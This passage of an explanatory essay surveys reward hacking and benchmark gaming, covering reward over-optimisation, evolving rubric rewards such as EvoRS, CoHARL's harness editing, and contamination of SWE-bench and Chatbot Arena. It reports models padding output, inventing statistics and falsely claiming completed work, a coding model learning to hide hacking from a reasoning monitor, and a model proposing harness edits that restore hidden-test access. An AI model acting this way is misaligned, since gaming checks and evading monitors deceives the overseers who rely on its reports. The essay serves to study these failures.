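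For 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in that agent's data, Rajan's system produced a new test that the wrong fix failed and the correct one passed. This is good evidence that targeted tests can close coverage gaps, provided that a correct fix is available to check them. But Rajan didn't train a model with the repaired tests, so their effect on later gaming is unknown. The paper cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP in which training with leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 percentage points in accuracy on held-out problems. Leaky tests may do little harm in that setting, or accuracy on held-out problems may be a poor measure of the harm.

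## Can a learned reward keep up with the model it trains?

A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't check mechanically whether an essay is persuasive or a role-played character is believable, so training on such tasks relies on a learned or written reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to give the preferred output a higher score. Alternatively, developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a language model marks each output against it.

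Either kind of reward only approximates what people want, so the main danger is an error in the scoring rule, which new prompts alone can't fix. Suppose the longer essays in a reward model's training data were usually better. If the reward model favours length, it will rank most of those essays correctly. But training a language model on this reward makes high-scoring outputs more common, so its essays keep getting longer. Eventually they are longer than almost anything in the reward model's data, and further length raises the score without improving the essay. The unchanged reward model is now scoring outputs unlike those on which it was reliable. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward over-optimisation.

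### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against a fixed proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

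*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of training data it had. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.5 as an illustration.

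| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β). So whatever the constants, a model that moves about 2.7 times the best distance ends up no better than when it started. The proxy score is still rising at that point, so it doesn't show the loss.

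Larger language models began with better outputs and gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty that reduced the reward as distance grew. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Such a penalty can stop a model from going past the peak, but in their experiments it didn't make the peak higher.

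Some later methods train directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not help and may have made over-optimisation worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had more success by combining several reward models, which makes the quirks of any one harder to exploit.

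### Updating the reward on recent outputs

When outputs move away from the reward's training data, one response is to collect the latest outputs, label them and retrain the reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over several rounds, again with a gold model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The most reliable version restarted the language model from its original state in each round. Restarting presumably helped by discarding the ways the model had learned to exploit earlier rewards, but it also limited how much the model could gain.

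*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model and the language model together. The researchers tested it on mathematics problems with known answers, so they could measure accuracy on a separate set of problems independently of the reward. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% after about 120 training steps, while the reward jumped to almost 1.0. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%.

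Updating the reward therefore prevented a collapse, but the final accuracy was almost the same as the fixed version's just before it collapsed. A developer could have got a similar model by stopping the fixed version in time, but knowing when to stop would have required the correct answers. With those, the developer could simply have rewarded the model for matching them, which also improved accuracy steadily in the same experiment.

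A more adversarial approach looks for the reward's weaknesses before the main training starts. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" to find outputs that exploit a frozen reward model. An "Auditor" learns to recognise these outputs from the reward model's internal activity, then limits the reward for suspicious outputs during the main training. The method led to less flattery, padding and gaming of code tests than other strong methods. The Hacker resembles Hillis's parasites, but the arms race ends before the main training begins, so the Auditor may miss tricks that the Hacker didn't find.

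### EvoRS: editing the reward during training

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on writing and role-play for 120 steps. At each step, the model produced four outputs for each of 32 prompts, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored them with a rubric. Every five steps, an agent based on GPT-5.4 inspected recent outputs and how each part of the reward had scored them.

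The agent looks for outputs that score well without being good, for faults that the reward ignores, and for scores too similar to guide training. Scores that are too similar are a form of disengagement, and fixed rewards are prone to it. When Li and colleagues used a checklist to score outputs from a run with fixed rubrics, the share of prompts whose outputs all got the same score rose from 19% at the start to 53% at the end.

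The agent can make only certain types of edit to the criteria, the way an output earns marks on them, or the way the marks combine. It doesn't score outputs itself. It proposes several versions of the reward, and the system uses each of these and the current version to score the same 48 recent outputs. A new version has to correct the fault without spoiling the scores of good outputs or removing useful differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt. If none does, the system keeps the current version.

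In one writing run, the agent found that many outputs contained word-count tags, unfilled placeholders and other template remnants, and that some of these outputs still scored highly. At step 15 it added a guard, a number of at most 1 that multiplies the whole score. A guard can lower the score much more than an extra criterion would. If an essay scores 0.80 on each of six criteria, adding a seventh for clean text and scoring the essay 0 on it lowers the average only to 0.69, while a guard of 0.5 lowers the original score to 0.40.

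The agent adjusted the guard several times afterwards. The system rejected one stricter version because it also penalised ordinary technical writing. Another change, proposed at step 90, would have created a new loophole by automatically passing any output for which the scoring model listed no flaws. Running the change on recent outputs exposed the loophole before it could affect training.

### Did the edits reduce gaming?

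Li and colleagues defined the hacks they would count before comparing any methods. People read outputs from the untrained model and identified three patterns in writing:

- invented statistics, sources or expertise
- claims that the text meets its requirements, such as its word limit
- concentrating on one visible quality, such as structure, at the expense of the task

For role-play, they used only one pattern, padding with generic drama. They then froze the list and had a language model apply it to the final outputs without being told which method had produced them. The agent editing the reward never received the list.

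This separation may be weaker than it sounds. The paper also describes advice that the agent receives during writing runs, which includes a list of hacks to look for: invented authority, self-certification and "dimension coupling". These are almost the same three patterns that the audit measures. The paper presents such advice as experience gathered during training, but it doesn't explain where this list came from. If the researchers wrote it, the agent had been given a rough description of what the audit would measure.

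The table compares EvoRS with four other rewards. The hack rate is a share of outputs for writing and a share of the model's turns for role-play. Quality is the average score from three separate language models.

| Reward used in training | Writing: hacks | Writing: quality | Role-play: hacks | Role-play: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 54.9 | 6.1% | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 13.8% | 56.3 | 7.4% | 59.9 |
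| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 56.5 | 8.5% | 60.0 |
| Criteria added from recent outputs (RLER) | 11.0% | 56.2 | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| Criteria written for each comparison (OpenRS) | 10.1% | 56.4 | 8.8% | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 57.0 | 5.3% | 65.7 |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 5.4% | 56.3 | 7.2% | 60.6 |

With a fixed rubric, hacks on writing tasks nearly doubled even though quality rose slightly. RLER and OpenRS also adapt to the model's outputs, but they change only the criteria. They had fewer hacks than the fixed rubrics on writing tasks but more on role-play, so changing the criteria doesn't reliably reduce hacks.

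The bottom row shows the results of using EvoRS's final reward from the start. In writing, this produced no more hacks than letting the reward evolve. The difference between 5.4% and 6.5% could easily be chance if the audit covered about 1,000 outputs, the size of the writing test. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the final reward itself rather than from continuing to change it. Similarly, a fixed set of tests from Code-A1's trained tester worked almost as well as tests that kept adapting.

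In role-play, using the final reward unchanged from the start did much worse on both hacks and quality than letting the reward evolve during training. A reward adjusted to a well-trained model may not suit an untrained one. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward must keep evolving, but their evidence is much stronger for role-play than for writing. Even on quality, EvoRS beat the fixed prompt-specific rubrics on only 502 writing prompts and lost on 463. In role-play, it won on 145 and lost on 49.

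A second audit tested whether the reward ranked outputs sensibly. In each of 480 groups, three language models ranked four outputs for the same writing prompt without seeing the scores or the training method. Li and colleagues combined the three rankings and compared the result with the reward's order. At most points in training, EvoRS's rewards agreed with the combined ranking more often than the other methods' rewards did.

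However, one of the three judges was GPT-5.4, the model that edited the rewards, so the ranking and the reward could both reflect its preferences. The judges agreed on 84% of pairs. When people ranked 20 of the groups, they agreed with the combined ranking on 71% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The audit is therefore better evidence that the rewards matched language models' judgments than that they matched people's.

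### When the reward and the model share a mistake

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator and a model that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. In this form of collusion, the model produces outputs the evaluator rates highly, and the evaluator learns from those outputs to treat them as good work, so both appear to be doing well.

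The simplest case is a model that judges its own answers by majority vote. Suppose it answers a question 16 times. It answers 12 seven times, 15 five times, and gives four other answers once each. The correct answer is 15. If answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the group average is 0.44. By the formula for advantage in the previous section, each answer of 12 has an advantage of 1.13, and every other answer, including the correct one, has an advantage of −0.88. Training therefore makes 12 more common and more likely to win the next vote.

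*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 answers are the same, none has an advantage, so the reward can't correct a wrong one. This reward adapts to the model, since the majority answer is recalculated every time, but it contains no information from outside the model.

More elaborate systems can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues' survey cites URPO, in which one model both produces answers and judges them. When the model generated all of its own rewards, it often failed to become a reliable judge, and it needed human preference data as well. This supports the warning but doesn't show how much human data is enough.

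The survey also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning to detect reward hacking. The monitor worked well until the researchers made its verdict part of the reward. The model could then learn to keep hacking without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a drop in detected hacks would have looked like progress even though the hacking continued.

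Wang and colleagues suggest preventing collusion with either outside human preferences or an adversarial contest between evaluator and model. But like any evolving scoring rule, the contest still needs outside information about which outputs are good. APO, one of the adversarial methods they cite, doesn't collect new human labels at every step, but it still uses some.

EvoRS has some protection from collusion because the model that scores the outputs and the one that edits the reward both stay fixed during training, so neither can drift towards the trained model's habits. Comparing several edits before adopting one also seems to matter, since hacks in writing rose from 6.5% to 10.8% without this step. But no person labels outputs during training, so the system depends on GPT-5.4 to recognise bad writing. If GPT-5.4 mistook invented statistics for good evidence, it would be unlikely to add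 a penalty for them, and comparing edits on recent outputs might not reveal the problem either.

### CoHARL: changing the software around the model

An evaluator can also stay fixed while other parts of the system evolve. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent together with its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads records of the agent's successes and failures and rewrites the harness code. The agent trains with up to eight versions of the harness at a time. In the final evaluation, a software problem counts as solved only if the agent's fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before.

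The agent solved 27.6% of 110 recent problems when both the model and the harness changed, 21.2% when only the harness changed, and 20.3% when only the model changed. Each result comes from a single training run. In a shorter comparison with one attempt per problem, the agent solved 28 problems when trained with CoHARL and 22 when trained with a fixed harness, a difference that could be due to chance.

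A model that is allowed to rewrite the harness could give the agent access to the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues blocked this access in the original harness and added an automatic check for attempts to restore it. In a separate search, with the agent's training switched off, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed six edits in six rounds, and the check rejected all of them for trying to restore access. In the main run, an inspection of the five accepted versions found no such access.

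The six rejections show that the risk was real in that search, but not how often an attempt would get past the check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that information about the tests could have leaked in ways their inspection didn't cover. A harness could also affect which attempts the agent learned from, even though it couldn't change the final evaluation. Before each update, the system discards groups of attempts whose scores are all the same, and some evolved harnesses changed how those scores were calculated.

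An earlier pilot shows why they preferred tests to a model's opinion. They trained a smaller agent on a mixture of test results and a language model's judgements, and within ten steps the rate at which it falsely presented work as complete rose from 31% to 78%. The pilot had no comparison without the judge, so it can't establish that the judge caused the rise. But it shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a reward that depends partly on how its work looks.

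### What outside grounding costs

People can label any kind of output, including essays, but collecting enough labels is expensive. EvoRS's 120 training steps produced 15,360 outputs. Even if people checked only the 48 outputs used to compare rewards at each update, one run would need about 1,150 judgements. People also disagree about quality, and labels become less useful as the model's outputs change. In the experiments with repeated retraining, over-optimisation persisted even though a gold model could supply labels on demand.

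Once written, executed checks take less compute per output, and they aren't subject to a language model's preferences. But they cover only what a program can measure. A check can find an unfilled placeholder in an essay but can't determine whether the argument is sound. Wang and colleagues point out a similar gap in mathematics, where checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a valid derivation. Developers also have to keep the checks out of the model's reach, which in CoHARL meant inspecting every proposed change to the harness.

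A frozen audit, such as EvoRS's list of hacks, takes little human effort to apply because people define the patterns once and a language model counts them. It can show that gaming is increasing only for the patterns on the list. EvoRS's list came from the untrained model's outputs, so it could miss a trick that appeared only after training. To update the list, people would have to read outputs from late in the run. If developers used the audit's results to choose between rewards, the audit would become part of what they were optimising, and they would need another audit to check the result.

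## Do benchmarks that keep changing resist gaming?

Public benchmarks have the same weakness as an audit that never changes, because developers use the scores to decide which training methods and model versions to keep. A benchmark's questions and answers may also end up in models' training data. Changing the benchmark regularly should help, but how much depends on whether the change is to the questions, the marking, or the rules for reporting scores.

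### How a fixed benchmark decays

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix issues that programmers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and its change has to pass tests that it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

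Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct fixes because they required unnecessary details. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another 18.8%, the tests rejected correct fixes for lacking features that the description left out.

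The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes, because it covered problems that o3 often failed.

Memorisation is a separate fault. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model remembered, so the results show that answers had leaked but not how much the leak raised scores.

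The two faults can reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involved Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally capable model that wasn't trained on Django's release notes would probably have failed.

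OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less memorisation. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

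Models can pass broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but the engineers labeled all but 482 tasks as broken, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the tasks they considered broken. Some of those tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Copying was also possible, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories.

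SWE-bench Pro had new tasks but still marked solutions using tests that programmers had written to check one particular change. New questions can replace those whose answers models have memorised, but marking errors will return if the benchmark's designers keep the same method of marking.

### How much does memory add?

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of familiarity by disguising the software in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it, without changing its behaviour. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

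| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on 300 problems chosen for strong signs of leakage. Most of the effect came from the new names. Rewording only the description didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered the DeepSeek model's score by two points.

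Odd names could make code harder to understand even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but the sample is small. If the score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have lost only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The disguise also removes general familiarity with well-known software, which helps in real work, so not all of the lost points came from gaming.

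Current models still reproduce public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests them on building whole programs from a specification and measures how much of the result matches the original program in runs of 12 code tokens. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did.

### Fresh questions on a schedule

Benchmark designers can avoid most memorised answers by using questions newer than a model's training data. LiveBench adds questions based on recent material such as maths competitions and news articles. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so anyone can score a model separately on problems from before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4o did worse on problems released after its cutoff, mainly on those from the website LeetCode.

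Similar gaps appear in mathematics. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% higher on competitions from before its cutoff, with smaller gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-R1. *MathArena* (2025) compared two years of the AIME, an American school competition, and found that many models did better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10–20%. But eight of the 2025 problems already existed online in a similar form, so even a new competition may not consist entirely of new questions.

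Models can score higher on old questions than on new ones even when no answers have leaked. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have been trained on the answers, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is legitimately more useful for predicting events close to its cutoff than later ones. Programming contests can also become harder from one month to the next, which would lower scores on newer problems.

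Zhang and Stadie therefore compare each model with others with different cutoffs. Suppose a model's score drops from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, while the comparison models drop from 80% to 74% on the same problems. Six of the 15 points probably come from harder problems, which leaves nine that are specific to the model. On LiveCodeBench, this method gave a drop of 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested.

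Those models are now old, and the evidence for newer ones is mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff on the Brier scale, where a forecast of 50% always has an error of 0.25, but only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 and three other leading models with models from different companies, none of the four had a significant drop at its own cutoff, though they could have missed a small one.

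The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword the LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and the clear gap for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. They also tested models on questions based on research papers. When models had to fill in blanks in the original abstracts, they did worse on most measures for papers published after their cutoffs, but not when they answered questions that a language model had written from the papers. Rewording may remove much of the benefit of having seen a question, but it also hides the evidence that the source was in the training data.

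Leaked answers can change which model seems best. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions and again on 94 that none of them could have seen. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.532, although some of that disagreement could be noise from the smaller set.

Once a newer model trains on the added questions, they are no longer new to it, so the designers have to keep adding more. Because new questions of the same type don't target particular weaknesses, a shortcut that works on most contest problems can keep working after every update, as the block-expanding shortcut did on fresh random strings.

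### Questions written to defeat current models

Adversarial data collection is closer to Hillis's method, with people in place of the parasites. In 2020 Nie, Williams and colleagues used it to build *Adversarial NLI*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Writers saw a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement the current model would get wrong. Other people checked the answers. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, extended the approach to other language tasks.

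The human checks supply correct answers where automatic testers often make mistakes. But a model trained on questions written to defeat a model might learn only to handle the writers' tricks. Kaushik and colleagues tested this in 2021 for answering questions about a text. They randomly assigned writers to write questions that would defeat a model or to write questions with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets than models trained on the ordinary questions, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources. Automata that evolved against hostile strings over-specialised in a similar way.

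In 2022 Wallace and colleagues got a more favourable result with 20 rounds of data. On a test set compiled by experts, models trained on questions aimed at continually improving models made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary questions. Wallace and colleagues argue that a few rounds fix only a few kinds of error, while many rounds together can cover most of a task.

Their explanation fits both results, but the studies differed in more than the number of rounds. They used different tasks, and Wallace and colleagues collected examples for only a small set of passages. Twenty rounds may be enough to cover a small set thoroughly without improving a model's performance on unfamiliar text, which Kaushik and colleagues measured. Both studies also concern training on the questions. A benchmark that nobody trains on could still expose a shortcut, even if training on its questions would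 make a model too specialised.

### New editions after the old one is solved

The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its whole benchmark when models get close to solving it. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The best score at release was 0.50%, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness, which connects every model to the games in the same way.

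Rising scores alone don't show gaming, because models would score higher whether they had become better at reasoning or their developers had tuned them to this kind of puzzle. A low score on a new edition also doesn't show that earlier results were undeserved. Games need different skills from grid puzzles, and the foundation designed them to be hard for current models.

A more informative check would use unpublished puzzles of the old type, with human results to confirm that they are as hard as the published ones. A model that had memorised the existing puzzles would do much worse on these. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles might not, so a different kind of task would be needed to test whether its ability was more general.

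What a new edition does reliably is prevent disengagement, since harder tasks can separate models that all scored nearly 100% on the old ones.

### Gaming the rules of a changing benchmark

Chatbot Arena gets new questions all the time. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

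P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

where π is a model's strength. Because nobody can memorise questions that users haven't asked yet, the design looks hard to game. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that companies could do so through its rules.

The site let companies test unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4. If a company publishes only its highest score, that score will tend to be too high even when all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck.

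On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a model's opponents are as strong as it is and there are no ties, the standard error of its score after n votes is about (400/ln 10) × 2/√n. The table shows how far, on average, we would expect the highest score among several identical versions to exceed their true score.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
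| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a similar figure from its own simulation, about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' estimates are much larger, but inconsistent. A summary in their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues' simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary.

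Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a company exploits noise when it publishes the better of two scores. Votes cast after release reduce the resulting inflation. If the inflated score rests on 3,000 votes, another 3,000 roughly halve the excess.

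If voters really do prefer one version of a model, collecting new votes won't remove its advantage. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if voters prefer the better model, but they may also reward a pleasing style. Meta had customised the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard for human preference, according to a statement by the leaderboard's operators quoted in Willison (2025). The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version. If voters favour a style whatever the question, new questions won't correct for it, just as new test cases won't correct a flawed scoring rule.

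Companies also receive the questions that users put to their models, and Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. When they increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against another model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a company would gain on the live site.

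Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has its own reputation to protect. LMArena says that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Willison considers LMArena's first reply inadequate because it didn't address companies choosing among dozens of unpublished scores. The policy LMArena (2025) adopted in September still lets companies test several versions privately, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. Those votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried.

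### The cost of changing the questions

If one model scores 80% on last year's questions and a newer one scores 60% on this year's, we can't tell which is better without some link between the two sets. Suppose both also answer a shared set of questions, on which the older model scores 50% and the newer one 73%. A simple statistical model treats the log-odds of a right answer as ability minus question difficulty, and assumes that all the questions in a set are equally difficult. Under these assumptions, the newer model is clearly better, and the older one would score only about 36% on this year's questions.

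The common questions have to stay the same, so they can leak like any fixed benchmark. If the newer model had memorised some of them, this calculation would exaggerate both the model's improvement and the difficulty of the new questions. Running the older model on the new questions avoids this problem, but only while the older model is available.

Chatbot Arena compares models through shared opponents, which works best if all the models keep appearing in matches as the questions change. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, they retired one model before the mix of tasks changed. This changed the final ranking of the other three, because their old results against the retired model no longer reflected the current tasks.

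Choosing questions because current models fail them creates a different bias. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. If a benchmark keeps only the questions the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%, although they are equally good. Such questions may also be rare in ordinary use, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how often a model would fail in practice.

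Selecting for difficulty also concentrates faulty questions in the benchmark. Suppose 5% of the questions in a pool have faulty marking that rejects every correct answer. If a model fails 10% of the sound questions, about a third of its failures come from faulty ones. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound questions, the share rises to almost three-quarters. The high rate of flaws among the problems that o3 often failed fits this pattern. Designers who build a new edition from such failures will need to check the marking more carefully as models improve.
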